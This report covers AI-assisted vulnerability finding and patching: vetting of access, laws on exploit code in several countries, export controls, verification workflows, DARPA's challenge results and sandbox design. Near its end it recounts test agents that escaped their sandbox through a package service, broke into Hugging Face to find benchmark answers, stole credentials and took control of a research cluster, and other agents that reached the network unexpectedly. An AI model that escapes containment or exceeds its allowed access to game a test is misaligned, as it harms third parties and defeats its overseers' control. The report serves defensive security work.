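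Anthropic can withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides that application too. The US government's role in Specialized Access adds a political problem, because a European electricity company that wants to test its own grid at that level has to go through a review involving a foreign government.

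A developer that admits the wrong people may be liable or face export controls, but it doesn't have to make every vetting decision itself. Anthropic already accepts accreditations from outside bodies as evidence. If several AI developers accepted the same credentials, testers could prove themselves once, and no single company's opinion would matter as much. But a mistake by the accrediting body would then give the wrong people access to all of those developers' models.

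### Matching the method to the request

Open access with a narrow margin makes the most sense for secure coding, patching and ordinary searches of source code. Defenders make these requests constantly, so even a small rate of false alarms wastes a lot of their time, and attackers can get the same help from many other models.

Blocking everyone works well for ransomware, because few honest people need it. If half the people who ask for it are criminals, roughly half or more of the blocks are correct, compared with 2% in the earlier example. Vetting would add little, because hardly any approved user has a good reason to ask for it.

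Vetting users works best for exploit development, because many honest people need exploits and their requests look like an attacker's. The checks can be light for a proof of concept that runs on a test server, but should be stricter for a reliable exploit or an attack on a live system. Proofs of concept that a small public model can write may need no vetting, since a two-day wait for approval would delay an honest engineer but barely affect an attacker, who could use the public model instead.

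Finding flaws that only the best models can detect should also be limited to vetted users, but only until other models can detect them too. Developers would need to review that boundary every few months and move work into the open category as cheaper models become able to do it. Organisations with no security staff would gain little from a looser classifier or a vetted account, because nobody there would know what to ask for. A scanner that gives them a patch to approve is more useful.

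## The law on writing, holding and sharing exploit code

Approval from an AI company lets an engineer obtain exploit code, but it doesn't give them the right to run it on other people's computers. Many countries have separate rules for running an exploit, for writing or keeping one, and for sharing one, so an engineer can obey one rule and still break another.

Before running model-written code that triggers the bug in the over-reading server, the engineer has to establish who controls every machine the code will reach, whether they have agreed to this kind of test, and what else the code does. Checking what else it does takes more care when a model wrote the code, because it may include a step the engineer never asked for, such as scanning neighbouring machines that belong to someone else. Anyone who plans to share the code also needs to consider what the recipient will do with it and which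 country the recipient is in.

### United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. It has no general offence of writing or possessing exploit code, so the engineer can write the message, keep it and usually publish it. Someone who gives it to a thief to help with a break-in can still be guilty of aiding the crime. Using it on a stranger's server without permission is risky even if the engineer only wants to warn the owner, because the statute has no exception for good motives.

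The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because his job entitled him to use the database. Pfefferkorn writes in *America’s Anti-Hacking Laws Pose a Risk to National Security* that the ruling relieved security professionals but left them with some legal uncertainty. The ruling does little for a researcher who never had permission to use the system.

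In 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must try to avoid any harm, and must use the findings mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Finding flaws to extort the owners doesn't qualify, even if the extortionist calls it research. Under the department's charging rules, prosecutors also shouldn't charge someone with unauthorised access unless that person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

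The condition about avoiding harm could exclude some tests with AI agents. An engineer who sends one false message to a server and then stops has a good argument for meeting it, but the argument is much weaker for someone who tells an agent to find whatever it can on a live hospital network and doesn't watch it.

Under the policy, breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service also isn't enough by itself for federal charges. So someone who jailbreaks a model in breach of its terms is unlikely to face a federal hacking charge for that alone, though the company can close their account.

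The policy protects researchers less than a statute would. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) notes that researchers can't use it as a defence in court and that it doesn't protect them from civil suits. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors. Because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover someone testing whether a model gives dangerous advice. Johnson's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that HackerOne introduced a voluntary framework in January 2026 that includes this kind of research.

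The 2022 charging rules still seem to apply. In October 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the knowledge requirement from the department's website. However, the June 2 executive order on AI tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The order relies on existing crimes, so it doesn't make any previously legal test illegal, but prosecutors may look harder at borderline cases that involve AI. In guidance for companies issued on December 3, the department disclaims any role as a "general regulator" of AI but promises to prosecute criminal misuse, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

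### The Budapest Convention

Some laws also cover the code itself. The best-known international model is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany have joined. It directs members to criminalise making, selling, obtaining, distributing or possessing a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the person also intends it to be used for such a crime.

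The second paragraph of the article excludes liability when the purpose isn't criminal, such as authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Members can opt out of much of the article, and the United States has done so in part.

The design test doesn't help much with the over-reading server, because a security test sends the same message as an attack. The two cases have to be distinguished by intent. The design test is more useful for code that includes evasion or persistence.

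### United Kingdom

Whether someone commits an offence under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends mainly on what they intend or believe. It is an offence to make, adapt, supply or obtain an "article", which includes any program or data, intending it for use in a computer crime. Supplying an exploit is also an offence if the supplier believes someone is likely to commit a computer crime with it, even if the supplier doesn't want that to happen.

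An engineer who keeps the Heartbleed message to test a patch meets neither standard, but someone who posts a reliable exploit on a criminal forum while thousands of servers remain unpatched could easily meet the second.

Guidance for British prosecutors suggests asking whether people widely use a tool for legitimate purposes and whether it is sold through legitimate channels. Those questions suit an established commercial scanner, but a script that a model has just written has no users or sales history. Its owner would have to rely on other evidence, such as a testing contract and the conversation with the model.

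Running an exploit falls under a different part of the Act, which bans unauthorised access "irrespective of intent or motive", according to NCC Group, a security company that campaigns for reform. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised researchers a statutory defence. The government announced the reform in May 2026. Published shortly afterwards, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that the planned defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop once they identified a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real. Someone who suspected that a stranger's server had the over-reading bug could scan the server but couldn't send the false message to test for the bug.

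The proposed defence would also be open only to British nationals who conduct the tests personally and have accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people hold. The plan didn't address whether a test run by an AI agent counts as personally conducted. Officials reportedly worry that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. The concern is reasonable, but requiring researchers to stop after confirming a flaw and report it promptly would address much of it without excluding almost everyone.

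None of this had become law by the summer, when the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* said the change was still expected in a forthcoming National Security Bill. Even if the reported defence passes, it will cover scanning and leave section 3A unchanged.

### Germany

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code focuses more on the program itself. It forbids preparing certain data crimes by producing, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. When it took effect in 2007, security professionals feared it would make their ordinary tools illegal. In 2009, the Federal Constitutional Court held that it doesn't cover dual-use tools merely because criminals could use them. It covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with criminal intent and that intent shows outwardly. The court added that a person who obtains malware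 for an authorised test isn't preparing a crime.

It isn't obvious how to apply this to code written by a model, which has no criminal intent of its own. A court would probably look at the intent of the person who asked for the code, so the prompts could be important evidence for either side.

Section 202a, which covers access, can apply to researchers who never wrote an exploit. In 2024, a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 after he found a password stored in a company's software and used it to look at a customer database. He had been trying to fix a fault for one of the company's clients.

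In November 2024, Germany's justice ministry published a draft reform that would have allowed access necessary to find a vulnerability, if the researcher intended to report it. The draft changed the access offences but not the wording of section 202c. It would still have narrowed that section indirectly, because fewer acts of access would have counted as crimes that someone could prepare. The governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass the draft, and the next coalition promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty.

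| | Running an exploit on someone else's system | Writing or keeping one | Sharing one | Protection for good-faith research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A crime if the access is intentional and unauthorised | No general offence | A crime if the aim is to help an offence | A policy for federal prosecutors, with no defence in court |
| United Kingdom | A crime if the person knows the access is unauthorised | A crime if the person intends a computer crime | Also a crime if the person believes misuse is likely | A narrow defence for scanning, still only planned in summer 2026 |
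| Germany | A crime to get past a system's protection without authorisation | A crime if the program's purpose is criminal | The same test as for writing | A court ruling on dual-use tools; the 2024 draft didn't pass |

### Export rules on intrusion software

An engineer who breaks none of these laws may still need a licence to send exploit code abroad. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls for weapons and dual-use goods, added controls on "intrusion software". They defined this as software that is designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and that also takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

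The rule controlled the systems people use to create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but did not directly control the software itself. Because "technology" included technical know-how, the rule also covered vulnerability disclosure. A good report on a serious flaw explains how to get past the protections and run code, which someone developing intrusion software also needs to know. A researcher in Ohio who emailed such a report to a software maker in Brazil could have been exporting controlled technology.

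Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the rule. She writes that it threatened catastrophic delays for defenders, since incident response also depends on quickly sharing attack details across borders. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department proposed US rules in 2015 but withdrew them after researchers and companies objected.

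In 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response from export controls. The US rules, in force since 2022, include these exemptions and a wider licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception covers most ordinary exports of security tools but restricts sales to some countries and government customers. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

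The message for the over-reading server probably isn't intrusion software, because it neither hides itself nor defeats a protection, but an exploit that escapes a browser's sandbox probably is. Software that anyone can download freely generally falls outside the US export rules, so publishing an exploit to everyone may need no licence even though sending it privately to one customer would.

### The legal basis for restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5

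The Commerce Department's June 12 letter to Anthropic relied on two legal grounds rather than the intrusion-software rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies one as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

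The second ground is much narrower than the order. It might justify keeping Mythos from Chinese military intelligence, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give that concern a factual basis. But the letter covered every foreign national in every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has regularly sent confidential letters of this kind, usually to stop chip exports to particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

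The harder problem for the government is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends prompts and gets answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce's export bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, isn't an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

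Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough work, yet the rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be easier to do at scale, but a lawful order would still need a rule that covers it.

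Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. He separated three things the government might control: the model's weights, its answers, and all access to it. The weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Users do receive answers, and an answer that explains how to build a cyberattack tool could itself be controlled technology. He thought treating all access as an export would be much harder to justify. He wrote before the letter became public, and the letter restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular answers.

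The theory about answers seems the most promising basis for a future rule because it covers dangerous help rather than every conversation. But it would have the same problem as the 2013 Wassenaar rule. An explanation of a flaw can be controlled technology, or it can help someone repair the flaw, so the government would need exemptions for defenders from the start.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, so a court had much less reason to decide the question, and the government may try the same theory again. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control with technical thresholds for every developer, which would at least let companies tell in advance whether their models needed a licence.

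### The encryption analogy

Critics of the directive often compare it with US controls on encryption. In the 1990s, the government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies shipped browsers and web services with weak ciphers. Luta Security argues that this made it easy for attackers to steal data. In 2015, long after the government had relaxed the controls, researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and servers to use the weak export ciphers.

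Cody adds that officials investigated Phil Zimmermann, who had written an email encryption program, but couldn't stop already published mathematics from spreading. By 1996, the government had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive controls.

This is a good argument against restricting what many models can already do, such as finding ordinary bugs. It is a weaker argument against restricting a model that runs on a company's own servers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide within hours, whereas nobody could recall an encryption program once thousands of people had copies. Cody argues that a trained model is just a file that can cross a border in seconds, unlike the heavy chipmaking machines whose export the US and its allies have restricted with some success. That applies to open-weight or stolen models, but Fable's users never had the file. A better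 version of his argument is that open-weight models will soon catch up, although even then a restriction could give defenders some extra months.

Encryption mainly protects the person using it, and officials feared losing their ability to read messages. A model that writes exploits can help its user harm someone else directly, but it can also protect many people who never use it if a maintainer uses it to repair a popular program.

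The economic effect of the encryption controls is also less certain than people sometimes suggest. The cr.yp.to blog (2024) criticised a talk that linked the growth of online commerce to the relaxation of the controls in 1999, suggesting that Amazon may have grown simply because customers liked convenient shopping and low prices. The security damage from weak ciphers is much better evidence against the controls.

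### When a model wrote the code or an agent ran it

If someone asks a model for an exploit, reads it and runs it on a stranger's server, whether a model or a person wrote the exploit makes little difference to that user's liability. The model's developer is harder to prosecute. According to a Just Security article on generative AI and criminal law, prosecutors usually have to show that a defendant knew about a crime or meant to assist it, which is difficult when a product is unpredictable and has many lawful uses. The developer would presumably have an even stronger defence if the user had to jailbreak the model first.

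Agents raise a further problem because the person using one may not know what it is about to do. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. Techdirt reports that the court called an AI agent "a tool, not a person". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, under the court's reasoning, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers.

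An engineer who tells an agent to attack a server should therefore expect to be held responsible for the attack. But the court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win. The technical details also mattered. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, because the user's own browser sent the requests. A court could reach a different result for an agent that runs on the AI company's servers.

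The Hugging Face break-in in July happened during OpenAI's own tests with reduced safeguards, so there was no outside user to blame. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that no malicious person seems to have started the attack and nobody directed it step by step. At a Senate hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said the published reports would read like an indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't pursue a CFAA charge under the current statute.

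In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think a company could be liable for recklessness if it switched off safeguards and left a capable model connected to outside networks. They rely on a part of the CFAA that covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". But that wording still requires the access to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless, and OpenAI would say it never meant its models to enter Hugging Face's systems.

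Their main precedent, a 1991 decision upholding Robert Morris's conviction, has the same weakness. Morris released a self-copying program designed to enter other people's computers, and it spread across the early internet and did more damage than he expected. OpenAI, by contrast, had tried to keep its models in a closed environment.

This defence may weaken each time an agent escapes. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that after several such incidents, companies can no longer say they didn't know it could happen. A court might not accept this argument for a criminal charge, because knowing about a risk isn't the same as intending the result. The argument would probably be stronger in a negligence suit, where the victim only has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

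Federal investigators don't seem eager to test these theories. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel suggested concentrating on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including who approved it and how they planned to contain the model. Keeping similar records would help an engineer whose agent moved from a test server onto a neighbour's machine. A written scope, a network setting that should have blocked the outside connection and a log of the instructions would all be evidence that the engineer didn't intend the agent to access that machine, though they wouldn't necessarily stop the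 neighbour from suing.

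## Running a find, fix and verify loop

Engineers who own both the code and the machines it runs on have already settled most questions of permission, so they can focus on finding flaws, fixing them and checking the fixes. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), a guide that draws on the company's work with security teams, reports that AI has made flaws fairly easy to find and that most of the delay now comes from confirming, ranking and patching them.

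Anthropic divides the work into six steps. The table lists retesting separately because a bad patch can look fine until someone attacks it. The access rules listed apply to people without vetted accounts.

| Step | What the model does | What a person checks | Which rules apply | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a threat model | Drafts it from the code, documents and past bugs | Whom and what the system really trusts | No special access needed | Developers dismiss working findings as irrelevant |
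| Build a test environment | Helps install and build the program | That nothing inside can reach live systems | The owner of every reachable machine must agree | Unexpected network traffic |
| Search | Reads the code and lists suspected flaws | That the search covered the riskiest parts | Fable 5.1 and later search source code for anyone, and public Astra reviews code | Piles of duplicates |
| Confirm | Tries to disprove each finding | The evidence for serious findings | Fable 5.1 can write some triggering inputs, but public Astra refuses proofs of concept | Findings that nobody can trigger |
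| Rank | Merges duplicates and suggests a severity | The severity, given how the system is used | No special access needed | Too many "critical" flaws |
| Patch | Writes a small fix and a test | That the fix addresses the cause | Open to ordinary users | The crash stops but the flaw remains |
| Retest | Repeats the trigger, runs the tests and attacks the patch | Whether to accept the patch | Ordinary tests are open, but replaying an exploit may need vetted access | A new attack works, or a normal feature breaks |

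### The threat model and the test environment

A threat model describes what a system has to protect, who might attack it, and which people and inputs it trusts. For the server in the Heartbleed example, it might include the fact that strangers can send messages but only administrators can edit the settings file. Without this information, an AI model may report a flaw that only an administrator could trigger, or ignore a serious one because it assumes that strangers can't reach the server.

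One team that Anthropic worked with had a 40% false positive rate even though its proofs of concept worked, because the developers rejected bugs that didn't matter under the project's threat model. Another company's security chief said the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us". A third team found that 90% of the findings were exploitable on systems with a well-defined threat model.

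Anthropic suggests having the model draft the threat model and then interview someone who knows the system. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a product that also drafts a threat model for each project and lets the user edit it. If the user changes the severity of a finding, the product can use that correction in later scans.

Past bugs are also worth including. One team summarised hundreds of old security fixes and asked the model whether each was complete and whether the same fix was missing elsewhere. This turned up three exploitable flaws in an hour.

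The test environment, or sandbox, lets agents build the program and run triggers without affecting anything else. Anthropic recommends allowing network access only during setup, then saving a snapshot and cutting off every connection except the one to the AI model. The program under attack should run in a virtual machine, which isolates it from the host computer more strongly than an ordinary container. Passwords and access keys should stay outside the sandbox.

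The sandbox also has to resemble the live system. One scan reported a vulnerability that existed only because the agent had downloaded an older version of a library than the live system used. An engineer noticed this by reading the agent's transcript. Leaving out a login gateway can likewise produce false alarms, and leaving out a database can hide real flaws.

### Searching and confirming

In Anthropic's experience, a strong model finds fewer new bugs when given a long checklist, so the company recommends giving it a goal and some background instead. Anthropic also recommends dividing the code between agents. One team that simply added more agents got "tons of issues", but most were duplicates.

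Google's system starts with a crash instead. OSS-Fuzz, its free service for open-source projects, feeds programs huge numbers of strange inputs until they crash, a technique called fuzzing. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that the service now passes the crash to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that looks for the cause and writes a patch.

Every finding from OSS-Fuzz comes with an input that triggers it, so there are almost no false positives. But the automated patches cover only memory-safety flaws in C and C++. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would probably miss a bug that shows one customer another customer's invoice, because nothing crashes. A model that reads the code might detect the missing permission check, though someone would then have to confirm that it matters.

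Anthropic recommends having a second agent check each finding. This agent sees the code and the finding but not the reasoning of the agent that found it, and it assumes the finding is wrong. In the teams Anthropic worked with, this roughly halved the rate of unexploitable findings. Requiring the second agent to build a proof of concept brought the rate close to zero. When Anthropic asked the searching agents to check their own findings, they dismissed real flaws.

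OpenAI reports that Codex Security's false positive rate fell by more than half during testing, but it doesn't give the rate itself. A fall from 80% to 35% and a fall from 10% to 4% would both fit. In 30 days, the product scanned over 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many of those findings a person confirmed.

### When a proof of concept is worth the trouble

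A proof of concept is most useful when a flaw depends on how the whole system behaves. For example, the over-reading server might have a faulty function that no outside message can reach. Sending the false message to a test copy is a better way to check this than reasoning about the code.

A flaw may be real even if the agent can't build a proof of concept for it. The agent may lack the skill, or the sandbox may lack a component needed to trigger the flaw. Anthropic therefore suggests keeping such findings and marking them as unproven.

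A regression test that calls the faulty function directly is enough to justify a fix if it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Such a test takes little work to write, but it is weak evidence that the flaw is critical because it doesn't show that an outsider can reach the function.

Sometimes a reasoned argument is enough to justify a fix, without a working exploit. An engineer who finds a working password in public source code doesn't need to break in with it before changing it. The same goes for a bug that repeats a known pattern. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, three automated systems patched flaws they had never triggered, because a large function contained the same mistake five times.

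The evidence needed also depends on how disruptive the fix would be. A convincing argument is enough for adding one harmless length check, but an engineer should want stronger proof before changing how every customer logs in.

### Ranking the findings

One mistake can produce dozens of reports if many parts of a program call the same faulty function. Anthropic suggests merging reports by cause, then asking whether an attacker can reach the flaw, whether they need to log in, and what else has to be true for an attack to work. The model has to answer these questions before it assigns a severity rating, so that it doesn't rate every database flaw critical. As a starting point, Anthropic rates a flaw high or critical if a stranger can exploit it remotely with no special conditions, and low if the attack needs three or more conditions or works only locally.

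Overrated findings may be a bigger problem than false ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% were high or critical, so about 28% were real but overrated and 9% were false.

### Checking the patch

The basic test, as in the Heartbleed example, is whether the same trigger works before the patch and fails after it. *The History Is the Detector* adds a third run, in which the agent removes the patch and the trigger has to work again. This makes it less likely that something other than the patch stopped the trigger.

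All 23 patches in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) passed this test, but only 11 were for an independent project, and the results came from the agent's own record. According to the paper, the sample is too small to show whether the patches were correct in general.

A trigger can also fail because the test is broken. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore records three possible results: the trigger worked, the patch blocked it, or the test was inconclusive. A program that won't start counts as inconclusive. Without the third result, a patch that stops the server from starting would look like a successful repair.

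Anthropic recommends four checks, ordered from least to most work. The patched program has to build, the original trigger has to fail, the existing tests have to pass, and a fresh agent has to attack the patch. The invented patches in the next table show what the last three checks can catch, assuming the over-reading server has two functions that handle the same kind of message.

| Patch | Original trigger | Existing tests | Fresh attack | Is it correct? |
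|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a stated length of exactly 500 | Blocked | Pass | Succeeds with 400 | No |
| Stops answering these messages at all | Blocked | Fail | Blocked | No |
| Checks the length in only one function | Blocked | Pass | Succeeds through the other function | No |
| Checks both, but cuts a letter off the longest valid replies | Blocked | Pass, if no test covers long replies | Blocked | No |
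| Compares the stated and real lengths in both functions | Blocked | Pass | Blocked | Yes |

The fourth patch passes every check and closes the security flaw, but it breaks a feature that nobody thought to test. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a patch passes the replayed trigger and the existing tests but leaves the flaw reachable by another path. Both patches pass because the checks cover only the inputs that somebody has tried.

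*EviRepair* (2026) describes another repair system, which tests each patch with both legitimate inputs and variations on the attack. A separate agent then reviews the patch without seeing the patch writer's reasoning. This review matters because, as the paper points out, the system builds its own tests, so passing them isn't enough. Anthropic also wants a person to take responsibility for each patch. One team told the company that its patches were often so restrictive that they broke connections to other services.

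### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's two-year AI Cyber Challenge, a useful baseline for 2025, tested whether fully automated systems could find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. Seven of the 42 semifinal teams reached the final, where each had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

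The organisers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, taking ideas from old ones, so that the models couldn't reproduce memorised answers. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two. Late answers earned less, and inaccurate ones brought penalties.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes it as a share of the flaws identified. The systems patched about 80% of the flaws they found. The average patch took 45 minutes.

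The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and found that the teams had patched 12 of them. After the competition, DARPA offered the finalists more prize money for work on real projects. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the team that came second, shows that a task could be a successful trigger, a patch, a judgement on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking several of these, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That overstates what a single team working alone would spend per flaw, since the teams often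 repeated each other's work and the money also paid for the other results.

The scores also reflect reliability as much as skill. Zhang and colleagues found that basic techniques could solve about half the planted flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, gained most of its lead after close competitors' systems had stopped working.

Their most useful result for defenders is that many patches passed every automatic check but failed human review. They gave two simpler AI agents the correct trigger for each flaw, then had two people review the patches that passed. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of the rejected patches only hid the crash. Others put a limit on an endless loop without fixing its cause, and one left an image with the wrong colours at its edges.

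The competition systems mostly did better. The top two teams had patch accuracy of 84% and 79%. Two others had 32% and 23%, largely because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. The review of the simpler agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind current models, so its error rates probably overstate how often a current model would make the same mistakes.

### Patch correctness in 2026

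Newer research shows that the problem persists. In P2Patch, one agent writes a patch and another attacks it, and every successful attack becomes a test that the next patch must pass. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested it on 101 known vulnerabilities. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a new way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original trigger.

The final patches were graded on attacks that neither agent had seen. A single attempt by the coding agent Claude Code blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the project's official fix blocked, and P2Patch blocked 84.7%. Of the attacks that still worked against the official fix, Claude Code blocked 42.1% and P2Patch blocked 62.5%.

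Human programmers make similar mistakes. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a chosen folder. Until 2016, a file's name could make the library save it outside that folder. The 2016 fix checked only that the file's full path started with the same characters as the folder's path. If the chosen folder was called "target", a file could still be saved in a neighbouring folder called "target-old". The project didn't fix this until 2025. Testing the 2016 fix with a trigger from the original report would have missed the remaining flaw, because the fix did block that trigger.

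The 2025 and 2026 studies measure different things, so comparing them can't show how much patches have improved. Both suggest that defenders should plan at least one new attack on each important patch. If that attack finds no new exploit, one may still exist, because the attacking agent can try only a limited number of inputs.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The figures for November 2, 2026 show that a large search can produce many suspected flaws and that people have fixed few of them so far.

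| Stage | Findings | Per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 168 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 158 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 49 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 | 85 |
| Total reported | 5,087 | 134 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 96 |
| Patched | 629 | 17 |

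The security firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to serious findings and the rest may be less accurate.

A "real" finding may also be one that nobody needs to fix. Anthropic's count includes flaws that someone else had already reported and bugs that a maintainer won't fix because they fall outside the project's threat model. The team with the 40% false positive rate would have had a much lower rate under this definition, since the bugs it found were real too.

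Only 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%, had patches. Many reports were recent, and some maintainers had told Anthropic they couldn't keep up, so the unpatched reports weren't necessarily rejected. The patched share has roughly doubled since May, when Anthropic knew of 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws. The 629 patches are fixes that maintainers released, whoever wrote them, so the figure doesn't show how often maintainers accept AI-written patches. For comparison, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from CodeMender in its first six months.

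The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the early figures suspicious because so few flaws had patches and Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic has since published many of the fixed flaws. For unpublished ones, it posts a hash, a digital fingerprint that will let outsiders check that it didn't change the details later. The hash helps show that Anthropic had the findings when it said it did, but not that they are correct.

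Companies that fix their own code can move much faster than many open-source projects, because they can assign engineers to the work instead of depending on volunteers. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. But if a company can review only 50 findings a week, a search that produces 1,000 will mostly create a 20-week backlog.

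### Keeping the agents contained

An agent that builds and runs exploits can attack something other than its target. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents were being tested on the ExploitGym benchmark with reduced safeguards. They escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for help with the test questions.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that many of the agents already had the answers by then. They carried on because they thought the grading system would also check how they had got them. It didn't, so the attack did not improve their scores. The agents obtained some private data and login credentials from Hugging Face, and later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

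The test environment had no direct internet access, but it could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Anything the sandbox can contact is therefore a possible way out. Anthropic's method of installing packages first and then disconnecting the network removes this route. If the program needs a database or a login service, the engineer can put copies with made-up data inside the sandbox.

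OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that a compromised program shouldn't be able to change its own network limits. SecurityWeek reports that breaking into one workload should no longer be enough to reach the internet or internal networks. A small company can apply the same principle by blocking outside connections from a separate machine or through a cloud setting, so that an agent with full control of the sandbox can't turn the block off.

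Instructions to the agent are a weaker limit. One team told its model that it had no network access, but the model found that it could download from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Another team's agent replied to a GitHub issue during a scan. Neither incident did any harm, but both agents had permissions they didn't need.

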